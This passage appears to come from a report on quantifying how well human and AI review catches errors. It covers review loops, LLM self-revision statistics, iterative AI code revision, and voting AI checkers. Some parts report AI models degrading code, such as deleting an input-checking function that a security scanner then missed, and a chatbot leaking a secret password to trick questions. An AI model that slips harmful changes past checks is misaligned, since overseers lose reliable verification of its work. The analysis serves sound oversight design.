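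An organisation could likewise plant errors in drafts, which would also help it measure catch rates. It would have to choose them carefully, because planting misspelled names might do little to help a reviewer find missing paragraphs. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two different letters, and the benefit was greater for whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Planted cases may also add little where two people already check, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection compared with double screening.

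Another approach is to change the feedback. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images, and images with known answers were mixed in to provide feedback. When 50% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

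The researchers also asked some users for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and used the images with known answers to correct for the users' tendency to guess too low. With the 20% feedback, groups of nine missed about 9% of cancerous cells after this correction, compared with 28% for groups giving yes-or-no answers. The false alarm rate was only about 3%. The users' judgements evidently contained much of the information needed to catch the rare cells, but the users were too reluctant to say yes.

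Rewards can also help, which is consistent with Lijo's model. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that giving unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward.

### When there is too much to review

A reviewer may also check less because other work is waiting. Lijo's model can represent this by placing a higher value on the reviewer's time. Doubling the value of each minute spent on checking or repair roughly doubles the escape rate, from 0.85% to 1.7%. For drafts with a 2% error rate, the best checking time falls from 4.3 minutes to less than one minute. If an AI checker makes errors rare while the company produces far more drafts, the reviewer could therefore have almost no reason to read them.

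Similarly, software developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said that the burden of reviewing AI-assisted work could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported having more code changes to review, and 60.7% considered low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers at least a minor problem. Both surveys relied on developers' own accounts and did not measure how many errors escaped review.

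A study by He and colleagues used records of the reviews themselves. It covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026, at the company where the load on each reviewer doubled. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
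| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Because the total grew so much, these shares imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

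The decline seems more related to volume than to trust in AI-written code. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes were about as likely to receive a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to approval. The extra time may include waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers read them more closely.

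He and colleagues did not measure how many errors escaped review. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The AI tools may have caught what people used to catch, or the lost human reviews may have caught few serious errors. It may also be that more errors are escaping and have not yet been found.

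## Repeated review of the same work

Work often goes through review more than once. Suppose an AI system drafts a report and a reviewer rejects it for errors. The author may correct the errors and send the report back, which starts a review loop. The AI system may instead discard the report and generate new ones until one passes. Or someone may resubmit the same report unchanged, hoping for a more lenient reviewer. An organisation could call any of these several rounds of review, but their effects are very different. Correcting a report with many errors usually leaves fewer each time. Generating new reports doesn't make the one that finally passes any safer, and resubmitting a bad report makes it more likely to get through.

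### Correcting and reviewing again

Let N errors be present at the start of a round, and let the reviewer catch a share c of them. The author tries to fix each of those, and a share r of the fixes succeed. Each attempted fix also introduces b new errors on average. The round removes N × c × r errors and adds N × c × b, so

errors after one round = N × (1 − c(r − b))

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, 90% of fixes succeed and each fix adds an average of 0.07 errors (the rate Jones assumed for software), each round multiplies the number of errors by 1 − 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.07), or about 0.50. With perfect fixes, each round would leave 40% of the errors.

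Authors also change correct text. A reviewer may raise a false alarm, or an AI model may rewrite a whole document when asked to correct one paragraph. These changes add errors even when few are left to fix. For example, if a reviewer flags 40 correct passages in each round and the author introduces an error into 1 in 20, each round adds two errors.

| Rounds completed | Errors left with perfect fixes | Errors left with bad fixes | Errors left with bad fixes and two added errors per round |
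|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The last column falls towards about 4, not zero. At that level, which equals 2 ÷ (c(r − b)), or 2/0.498, each round adds as many errors as it removes. The reviewer would still find about 2.4 errors per round, so a steady supply of findings does not mean that the work is improving. A document that starts with fewer than four errors gets worse. If it starts with none, it has 2 after one round, 3 after two and 3.5 after three.

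The number of errors settles at a higher level if the remaining ones are hard to catch. If the catch rate drops to 30% in later rounds, the number settles at about 8.

Jones's 7% is low compared with some results for AI models. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a model revised 357 short programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them (8%). It broke 100 (28%) when it also received material that another model had produced to help it. These programs contained no known errors, so the rates apply more directly to false alarms than to repairs. If repairs of real errors carried the 28% risk, five rounds would leave about 10 of 100 errors instead of 3, even without the two added errors per round.

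Unnecessary changes can outnumber repairs. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) recorded what programmers did about every issue raised in review meetings. Of these issues, 18% were true defects, 60% led to changes in style or readability, and 22% led to no change. The programmers therefore made more than three changes to working code for each defect they fixed.

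### Two inspections of the same code

That experiment was mainly meant to compare ways of organising reviews. Porter and colleagues followed a team at Lucent Technologies that was building a compiler for developers of telephone switching software. Over 18 months, they collected data on 88 inspections by professional developers. For each inspection, they chose at random whether a review team would have one, two or four members, whether a second team with entirely different members would also review the code, and, if so, whether the author had to repair the defects from the first review before the second began.

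Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four did no better than two. Two separate teams found no more defects than a single team with the same total number of people. Repairing the code between reviews made no clear difference either, but only nine inspections used that arrangement. The programmers who wrote the code felt that this arrangement doubled their work. With two-person teams, it also took a median of 20 working days from the request for an inspection to the end of the review meetings, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. The researchers therefore stopped using it early.

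Fixing defects between reviews keeps the second team from reporting them again. At Lucent, the two teams rarely found the same defects, so there was little repetition to prevent.

Two teams of two did not find significantly more defects than one team of two. Two teams that find different defects should together find about twice as many as one, so this result suggests that each team found fewer than it would have alone. Reviewers may have relaxed because they knew about the other team. Defect counts also varied widely between inspections, so chance could also explain the result.

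Who did the reviewing seems to have mattered more than how the reviews were organized. In a follow-up analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) explained about half of the variation in defects found by the length of the code, its function, and whether two particular reviewers took part. Team size, a second session and repair between sessions explained much less. They picked out those two reviewers from a pool of 11 after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates the pair's importance.

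### When AI models revise their own answers

An AI model that reconsiders its answers can correct wrong ones and spoil right ones. If p is the share of answers that were right at first, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × share of wrong answers corrected − p × share of right answers spoiled

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change for freely available models that received no new information before revising. Two of the results show how much depends on p:

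| | Llama-3.1-8B, maths problems | Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 (17%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 381 of 1,089 (35%) | 122 of 349 (35%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 of 230 (19%) | 159 of 2,921 (5%) |
| Net change in right answers | +337 | −37 |

Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers by changing them to wrong ones, but it had so many right answers that revision lowered its accuracy. Reitich points out that when 95% of answers are right at first, the correction rate has to be 19 times the spoiling rate to break even. At that starting accuracy, a model that spoils more than about 5% of its right answers would lose accuracy even if it corrected every wrong one.

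Zhang found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. On the reading questions, Zhang tested five revision instructions with 11 models, and all five lowered accuracy on average. Instructions that pushed the model harder to change its answer lowered accuracy more.

A second review can also change nothing. OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of the 1,319 maths problems correctly, and then had to keep or change each answer. It kept every answer that the scoring program could read, including hundreds of wrong ones. Someone who knew only that the answers had passed a second check would not know that the check had caught no errors.

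If the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards a fixed level:

final accuracy = correction rate ÷ (correction rate + spoiling rate)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula in which the gap between current and final accuracy shrinks by a constant factor each round. They report that rates from a single round of revision closely predicted the results of later rounds. For the larger Llama model, the formula predicts a final accuracy of about 86.5%, down from 89.3% before revision.

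*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two revision methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three difficult sets of questions. The first method corrected 40.8% of wrong answers but made 7.5% of right answers wrong. The second corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. If these rates held over repeated revisions, accuracy would level off at about 84% with the first method and 91% with the second. If they also held on easier questions, either method would lower the accuracy of a model that already answered 95% correctly.

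Knowing which answers are wrong removes most of the danger of repeated review. Reitich re-examined an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 maths problems. After it reconsidered all its answers, only 183 were right. When the experimenters let it revise only the nine wrong answers, it corrected four, bringing the total to 195. The experimenters used an answer key to identify the wrong answers, but reviewers of real work don't have one. A reviewer with a low false alarm rate can provide part of the same protection.

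Advice from a weaker source can also be harmful. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 received a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

### Code security over ten rounds

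Two groups of researchers had AI models revise the same code ten times in a row, with no person involved between rounds. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of code in which experts and automatic tools had found no security flaws. GPT-4o revised each one under four kinds of instruction: make the code faster, add features, improve security, or simply make it better. Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

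The paper's headline figure is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The original code had none, so the percentage must be relative to some other baseline, and the averages are easier to interpret. Code that starts with no vulnerabilities can't end up with fewer, and the rise resembles the example above in which a document starts below its floor. Shukla and colleagues describe the growth as accelerating, but judging by their averages, it seems to have slowed from roughly 0.7 extra vulnerabilities per round to 0.4.

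Asking for better security led to 38 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 158 from asking for new features. But only 27% of the security rounds made the code safer overall, and most of those were among the first three. The researchers recommend a human review after at most three rounds by AI alone. They did not test such reviews, and they found no significant difference between consecutive rounds to support three as the threshold.

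In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 24 programs that already contained security protections. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the ten-round sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. The share was 28.6% when the instructions asked for better security. For three other models, the researchers counted only serious vulnerabilities, and between 4.2% and 10.5% of sequences got worse.

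These percentages leave out the sequences that improved. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per program rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano, fell by 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3 and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked for reliability problems, such as unfinished functions. It found more at the end than at the start in 42.5% to 52.5% of sequences, but the average number rose only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeated revision improved some programs, so a manager who looked only at the average could miss the many it made worse.

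An automatic check between rounds may not catch this damage. In one test, Chen and colleagues rejected any revision in which a security scanner found new vulnerabilities. The scanner's count never rose, but Claude Opus 4.5 found more hidden weaknesses at the end in 20.8% of sequences, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. In one example, a model asked to simplify some code deleted the function that checked users' input. The scanner missed this because the remaining code matched none of its patterns.

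The researchers suggest that a clean scan leads the model to make bolder changes, but the percentages correspond to 20 and 12 sequences out of 96, a gap that could be due to chance. When they combined the scanner with ordinary tests, the figure was 12.5%, the same as with no protection. The lowest figure, 2.1%, came from a system that also identified the security-critical parts of the program and rejected revisions that removed or weakened them. Limiting what the model can change reduces the errors each round adds and so lowers the floor.

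### Discarding a draft and generating another

Suppose 20% of an AI system's drafts are bad. A checker rejects 80% of the bad drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Each new draft then has three possible outcomes:

- It is bad and passes, with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.
- It is good and passes, with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%.
- The checker rejects it, with probability 24%, and the system generates another.

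By Bayes' rule, the share of released drafts that are bad is

0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.72) = 5.3%

After a rejection, the system starts again with a new draft, so the same calculation applies to every draft. The checker reduces the share of released drafts that are bad from 20% to 5.3%. Allowing more rounds makes it more likely that some draft eventually passes, but doesn't reduce that share further.

Requiring two independent approvals makes the released draft safer. The probability that a draft is bad and passes both checks is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.8%, and the probability that it is good and passes both is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 64.8%. The share of releases that are bad falls to 0.8/65.6, or about 1.2%, but the system has to generate about 1.5 drafts per release instead of 1.3. If the second checker instead passes half of the bad drafts that the first passed, 3.0% of releases are bad.

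Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested this kind of loop on two tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the other, a customer service chatbot had to keep a password secret, but revealed it in 11 of 50 replies to a trick question. Six AI checkers then voted on each new response, and the system generated another unless enough of them approved. Among 1,000 released responses in each task, 15.6% of the maths answers were wrong and 3.2% of the replies revealed the password. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its formula matches its predictions only with three.)

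Watts and Sokol had predicted 15.5% and 2.2% by assuming that all bad responses are equally likely to pass a checker. When they gave each response in their sample its own approval rate, the predictions rose to 17.2% and 4.2%. The two methods' predictions diverge much more as checkers are added, because the bad responses that survive are increasingly the convincing ones. In the maths task, each tenfold cut in the failure rate would cost about 3.8 times as much as generating one unchecked answer according to the first method, and about 9.9 times as much according to the second.

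They also calculate that a failure rate of one in a trillion is affordable. This calculation depends on the reply that checkers like best being a good one, which a small sample can't establish. Even if one in five of the chatbot's bad replies would convince every checker, a sample of 11 bad replies would include none of these about 9% of the time.

More rounds can even make the released work worse, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the AI system always fails on 10% of tasks and produces a bad draft 11% of the time on the rest, so 20% of first drafts are still bad. With one attempt per task, 5.3% of released drafts are bad, as before. When retries are allowed, most of the ordinary tasks still pass on the first attempt, but the tasks the AI always fails keep being retried, and each retry gives the checker another chance to pass a bad draft by mistake. With three attempts per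 task, 7.7% of released drafts are bad, and with no limit, 12.4% are.

### Resubmitting work until someone passes it

Sending the same bad draft back unchanged has a similar effect. If each review independently catches it with probability 80%, it gets past at least one of n reviews with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

| Submissions allowed | Chance that the bad draft passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
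| 3 | 48.8% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Resubmitting the same work until a reviewer approves it has the same effect as letting any one of several reviewers approve it. This can happen without dishonesty, since an author may sincerely believe the reviewer was wrong, or a program may automatically retry whenever a check fails. The AI checkers in the maths task approved wrong answers about 21% of the time. If every wrong answer had that chance on each try, about half would be approved at least once in three tries.

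When reviewers tend to catch the same errors, a chain of reviews lets more errors through, but resubmitting a rejected draft is less likely to get it approved. If all reviewers catch the same 80% of bad drafts, a draft that one has rejected will fail every time. Resubmission is most likely to get a bad draft approved when reviewers' decisions are erratic or when some reviewers are more lenient than others. An organisation can make this less likely by returning the work to the person who rejected it, or by showing the next reviewer the earlier objection, which primes that reviewer to find the error.

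### The same reviewer or a fresh one

A reviewer can miss an error through a lapse of attention or because they don't recognise it as an error. A second reading by the same person mainly helps with lapses. Suppose a reviewer would never recognise 25 of 100 errors, and on each reading catches 80% of the recognisable errors that remain. They find 60 errors on the first reading. They can recognise only 15 of the 40 left, so they find 12 on the second reading and 2.4 on the third.

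A fresh reviewer with the same catch rate but unrelated blind spots would find 24 of the 40. In practice the number will usually be lower, because some errors are hard for everyone. An equally good fresh reviewer will still usually find more than the first reviewer would on a second reading, but a much worse one may find fewer.

Strong AI models may benefit less from checking themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the more accurate DeepSeek. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, and the deeper ones that remain are harder to fix on a second attempt. This matches the example above, in which the first reading removes most of the errors that another reading could find.

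The Claude model detected only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected more than DeepSeek did. It seems that a model can sometimes fix an answer on a second attempt without being able to tell that the first was wrong. In that case, its catch rate as a reviewer is a poor guide to how well it would correct its errors by trying again.

### When to stop

A review loop should stop, at the latest, when a round adds as many errors as it removes. Nobody knows how many errors remain, but the number found in each round is a clue. In the example with two added errors per round, the reviewer finds 60, 31, 17, 10 and 6 errors in the first five rounds, and the number then levels off at 2.4 per round. Once the number stops falling, more rounds of the same kind won't help, but restricting changes to the flagged passages might.

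A low number of findings is harder to interpret. The reviewer with 25 blind spots finds only 2.4 errors on a third reading, although 28 were present when that reading began. When a reviewer finds little, it is therefore worth asking someone else to look before stopping.

The loop will often end earlier because later rounds take too much time for each error they remove. The first round removes about 48 errors and the sixth removes 1.5. If each round takes 20 hours, that is 25 minutes per error in the first round and about 13 hours per error in the sixth. Whether the sixth round is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would cause.

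The last corrections need a separate check. Of the 7 errors left after five rounds in the example, about 3 are in passages the author has just changed, either because a fix failed or because a change introduced a new error. Checking only those passages takes much less time than another full round.

An organisation can decide whether an AI model should revise its own answers by measuring the correction and spoiling rates on a sample with known answers. If first answers are already more accurate than the level towards which revision would move them, it can keep them. It could also decide case by case. Zhang trained programs to predict from a first answer whether revising it would help. With one model, revising only the answers the program selected raised accuracy on the reading questions to 86.0%, compared with 80.8% for first answers and 72.3% for revising everything. With another model, revising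 everything would have raised accuracy on questions about cause and effect from 56% to 84%, but the revisions the program chose brought no gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, because it is unclear from the records whether every program was tested on separate data.

When a system discards drafts and generates new ones, quality depends on how many approvals it requires. The limit on attempts identifies tasks on which the system keeps failing, so that a person can do them instead. The checks on each draft can stop as soon as the result is certain. If a draft needs three approvals out of six, checking can stop at the third approval or the fourth rejection, which saves money without letting any more bad drafts through.

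## Errors across a pipeline of many steps

Many AI-assisted processes have several steps, each of which can introduce errors. For example, an AI system might extract figures from a set of invoices, convert them to one currency, total them by department and write a summary. If a process has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of introducing an error, then 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, of runs will be free of errors without review.

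If a reviewer checks each step and corrects 80% of the errors, the chance that a step leaves an error behind falls from 5% to 1% (5% × 20%), and 90.4% of ten-step runs (0.99¹⁰) have no errors. Almost one run in ten still contains an error, even though each step is 99% reliable.

A single review of the finished work has the same effect as a check after each step if the reviewer still catches 80% of the errors. The ten steps introduce an average of 0.5 errors per run. Each error gets one check either way, so an average of 0.1 errors escape. Under the multiplication rule, the timing of a review makes no difference as long as an error stays the same until the review.

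### When uncorrected errors multiply

Errors often spread. If the AI system uses the wrong exchange rate, every figure it converts will be wrong, and so will the totals. Let g be the average number of errors that one uncorrected error becomes by the end of the next step. If a reviewer with catch rate c checks all the work after each step, and corrections create no new errors, then

errors after a step = (1 − c) × (g × errors carried in + new errors)

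In this example, each of three steps adds 10 new errors, uncaught errors double in the next step (g = 2), and each review catches 80% of the errors present (c = 80%). The first review leaves 2 of the 10 errors. Those 2 become 4 in the second step, which adds 10 more, and the second review leaves 2.8 of the 14. In the third step, the 2.8 become 5.6 and 10 more are added, and the last review leaves 3.1 of the 15.6. With only one review, at the end, the number of errors grows from 10 to 30 to 70, and the review leaves 14.

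This is the usual argument for reviewing early, but reviewing after every step also checks errors from the first step three times, while a single final review checks them once. Suppose each reviewer looked only for the new errors in the latest step. The 2 errors missed in the first step would grow to 8 by the end, the 2 missed in the second would grow to 4, and the third step would leave 2. The total is 14, the same as after one final review. All the benefit in this example comes from rechecking inherited work, so an organisation that tells reviewers to look only at the latest changes would lose it.

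Repeated checking can keep errors from growing without limit in a process of any length, provided that (1 − c) × g is less than 1. If errors double at every step, reviewers have to catch more than half of them. In the example, the number of errors never rises above about 3.3. If the catch rate were 40%, each uncorrected error would leave an average of 1.2 errors after the next review, and the total would keep growing.

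### Where to put the reviews

An organisation that can't review the work after every step has to choose where to place its reviews. The table shows the results of the same formula for different choices, and the number of corrections each one requires.

| Reviews take place after | Errors left | Corrections made |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 38 | 8 |
| Step 2 only | 22 | 24 |
| Step 3 only | 14 | 56 |
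| Steps 1 and 3 | 7.6 | 38 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 4.4 | 42 |
| All three steps | 3.1 | 32 |

A single review works best at the end, because a final reviewer can catch errors from every step. Early reviews are more useful as additions to a final review than as replacements for it. Compared with a single final review, reviewing all three steps avoids about 24 corrections, so the two extra reviews save time overall if each takes less time than 12 corrections. If corrections are too quick for that, the extra reviews are worthwhile only if they prevent enough errors.

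People often support early review with figures showing that defects cost more to remove later. Jones, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, warns that "cost per defect" is a seriously flawed measure. When a review finds fewer errors in the same time, as in the later rounds of a review loop, the cost per error rises even if the errors are no harder to fix.

One error can also cause several others, which affects how many a final review catches. If one wrong exchange rate produces four wrong totals, a final reviewer who notices any of them can trace it back to the rate and correct all four. If the reviewer had an independent 80% chance of noticing each related error, tracing would reduce the number of errors left by a single final review from 14 to 2.9. But four totals that use the same wrong rate will be consistent with each other, so a reviewer may well accept all of them.

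Some errors appear only in the finished work. One section of a report may count calendar years and another financial years, with each section correct on its own. If a report contains five such inconsistencies, reviewers who see only one section each will miss all five, while a final reviewer with an 80% catch rate will miss one on average. The finished work therefore needs a review even when reviewers have checked every step.

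### Dependence at every step

The figure of 3.1 errors assumes that a reviewer catches 80% of inherited errors, even though an earlier reviewer has already missed them. If reviewers catch only 40% of them, three reviews leave 7.3 errors, still about half the number left by a single final review.

Dependence has a similar effect when two people check each step. The earlier example had ten steps, a 5% chance of error at each, and errors that don't spread between steps. If two reviewers with 80% catch rates check every step independently, both miss 4% of errors, and 98.0% of runs are clean. At THERP's high level of dependence, both miss 12%, and 94.2% of runs are clean.

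With one reviewer per step, about 96 of every 1,000 runs contain an error. Adding ten reviewers prevents about 76 of those faulty runs if the reviewers are independent, but only about 37 if they are highly dependent.

### How nuclear analysts handle long chains

Nuclear safety analysts multiply far smaller probabilities, because a serious accident usually requires several systems and people to fail. Their probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) often use event trees, which start with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and split into success and failure at each later action. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each of which should reflect what has already happened on that path.

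In a probability tree for a reviewed step, one path might run from an error in the draft (5%) to a miss by the first reviewer (20%) and then a miss by the second (60%, if dependence is high), for a combined probability of 0.6%. The tree shows where the calculation needs the second reviewer's conditional miss rate, but it doesn't supply that rate.

The software for these studies usually discards combinations that seem too unlikely to matter. Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues (2014), in *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, explain that the software may discard a combination only because it treats its human errors as independent. In their example, three errors have separate probabilities of 1%, 0.01% and 1%, which multiply to 1 in 100 million. Given the earlier errors, the second and third probabilities rise to 50% and 6%, and the joint probability becomes 3 in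 10,000.

Their solution is to first set the probability of every human error to 100%, so that the software keeps all the combinations, and to assess dependence before discarding any. In a model with 89 possible human errors, this produced 1,292 combinations. A company reviewing AI work could likewise ask what two checks have in common before dismissing a joint failure as negligible.

Analysts can also add the shared cause to the model as a separate event. Suppose two reviewers use the same outdated manual, which hides 2% of errors from anyone who relies on it, and each independently misses 20% of the rest. The share that escapes both is 2% + 98% × 4%, or 5.9%. A third reviewer with the same manual would lower it to 2.8%, but no number of such reviewers could lower it below 2%. Replacing the manual would remove that limit for all of them.

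The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation for the power industry, published a method of this kind in 2025. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, describe how analysts group human actions that could fail for the same reason. The analysts must be able to explain how one cause would make every action in a group fail. The model then includes a single event for this shared failure, alongside the separate failures of each action.

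Their worked example concerns seven actions that help protect the seals of a reactor's cooling pumps. The estimated chance that operators fail to recognise the need for an action ranges from 0.014% to 2.7%. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives about 3 in a billion billion. The analysts looked for reasons why the operators would fail at all seven, such as missing an alarm or skipping a shared instruction, and judged each to be negligible or irrelevant. But they could not rule out that the operators were concentrating on another problem, so they used the method's standard value for that, 1 in 2,000. They note that operators did ignore the cooling of the pump seals during a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant.

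A simpler version of the method uses the lowest of the seven probabilities, about 1 in 7,000, as the joint probability. This is the highest the joint probability can be when nobody knows how the failures depend on each other. The other estimate can be higher because the separate probabilities left out the chance of concentrating on the wrong problem. Looking for a shared cause therefore also exposed a gap in the estimates for single actions. The values still depend heavily on judgement. A peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of how analysts form the groups.

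### Probability floors

Some shared causes are too unusual for anyone to list. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005), written for the American nuclear regulator, therefore suggests that the joint probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should be at least about 1 in 100,000, unless analysts can justify a lower value. One reason it gives is that random events such as a heart attack are hard to rule out.

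EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) treats a minimum probability of human failure as a placeholder for causes that nobody has thought of. It also acknowledges that the minimums in various methods are based on their authors' judgement, without objective evidence.

Floors can distort an analysis. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, give the example of two failure combinations whose probabilities are both below a floor of 1 in 100,000. Raising each to the floor gives a total of 2 in 100,000. But if the floor accounts for the chance that one person has a heart attack, that single event could cause both combinations, and the total should still be 1 in 100,000. A floor can also give the same probability to situations with two and five chances of recovery, which hides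 the benefit of the extra chances.

Presley and colleagues recommend using the floor to test a decision. Analysts first calculate the risk without it, then add it and check whether the result still meets the safety criteria. If it doesn't, they examine the combinations responsible. The newer method that Thornsbury and colleagues describe puts the floor into the model as one event linked to almost all the human failures, so the software should count it only once.

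Document review would need a much higher floor. In Yi's test on medical directories, multiplying the error rates of four AI models gave 1 in 27,000, but 2 of 380 fields were wrong, or about 1 in 190. An organisation planning to leave similar work unread could repeat its calculation with a floor of 1 in 200. If the risk is then too high to accept, its decision depends on assuming that errors are independent, and it should test that assumption first.

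### Cumulative defect removal in software

The software industry has long measured the combined effect of many checks. Jones put the average share of defects that American developers remove before release at about 85% in 2011, and reported that the best projects exceeded 99%. In his averages from more than 13,000 projects, developers removed 95% of coding defects but only 77% of defects in the requirements, which state what the software should do.

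Requirements come first, so their defects have the most opportunities to be caught. One likely explanation for the low figure is that later checks compare the program with the requirements, so a program that faithfully follows a wrong requirement will pass. A review of inherited work helps only if the reviewer has some way to tell that the work is wrong.

Jones uses two invented projects to show how defect removal accumulates across stages. The first has four rounds of testing, with catch rates of 38%, 40%, 35% and 42%. The second begins with formal inspections that catch 85% of defects, followed by four rounds of testing with catch rates between 40% and 47%. He gives the overall catch rates as 85.32% for the first project and 98.33% for the second.

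The two decimal places are misleading. Jones appears to have divided the delivered defects by the defects removed, although his definition requires dividing by all defects. He also subtracted some bad fixes that he should have added, as the opening section explained. Correcting both mistakes gives about 84% for the first project and 98% for the second. The mistakes almost cancel out, and the inspections still account for most of the difference between the projects.

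A bigger problem is that the examples multiply assumed catch rates. If inspections removed mostly the easy defects, the tests that follow should catch a smaller share of what remains. Jones instead assumes higher catch rates for the tests in the second project, and attributes them to inspections combined with a better development method. That may be right, but the example isn't evidence for it because the rates are assumed.

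His averages come from his own collection of projects, and his 90-day cutoff leaves out defects that surface later. Undiscovered defects also inflate the catch rate of a single stage if the total includes only defects found by the end of the process, which is one approach that *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks* describes. If 100 defects were present, an inspection found 60, and later tests found 20, the inspection would appear to have caught 75% instead of 60%. The more the inspection and the tests miss the same defects, the more this method overstates the inspection's catch rate.

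### AI-assisted review of food-benefit payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates a process in which an error must pass through three separate stages before it is removed. From October 2027, American states whose payment error rates are too high will have to cover part of the cost of food assistance benefits. The threshold is 6%, measured as the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. The simulation uses government audits of real payments from the 2024 fiscal year and adds a hypothetical AI tool that checks each case before payment.

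The tool can detect only errors that leave a trace in the case file. It could notice that a caseworker copied a wage incorrectly from a payslip, but not that an applicant had failed to mention a second job. Flagging and human correction each succeed 80% of the time, as noted earlier, so the share of all errors removed is

share detectable × share flagged × share corrected

If 70% of errors were detectable, the process would remove about 45% of all errors (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8). The simulation uses the recorded errors and their sizes, so the results vary between states.

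In the data, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) start at or above the threshold. Reviewing only what the AI flags brings 19 of them below it. The simulation also tests a combined process, in which reviewers check all the flags and then search the cases that have none. Each search has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in one part of a case. The combined process brings 26 jurisdictions below the threshold.

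| Assumption changed | Below 6% with AI flags only | Below 6% with the combined process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer types of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can detect more types of error | 27 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| People correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| People correct all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |

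What the AI can detect matters most when people review only what it flags. Even perfect flagging from the existing files would bring only two more jurisdictions below the threshold, while a tool with access to information about unreported income and similar problems would bring all 27 below it. Giving the tool better evidence may therefore help more than improving how it reads the existing files.

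Flagging and correction have equal effects in the first column because the process multiplies them. In the combined process, a failed correction does more harm than a missed flag, because a person may still search a case in which the AI flags nothing. When the AI does flag something, reviewers check only the flag, so even a false alarm can cause them to miss a real error elsewhere in the file. Also searching the unflagged parts of flagged cases brings all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, though it usually costs more.

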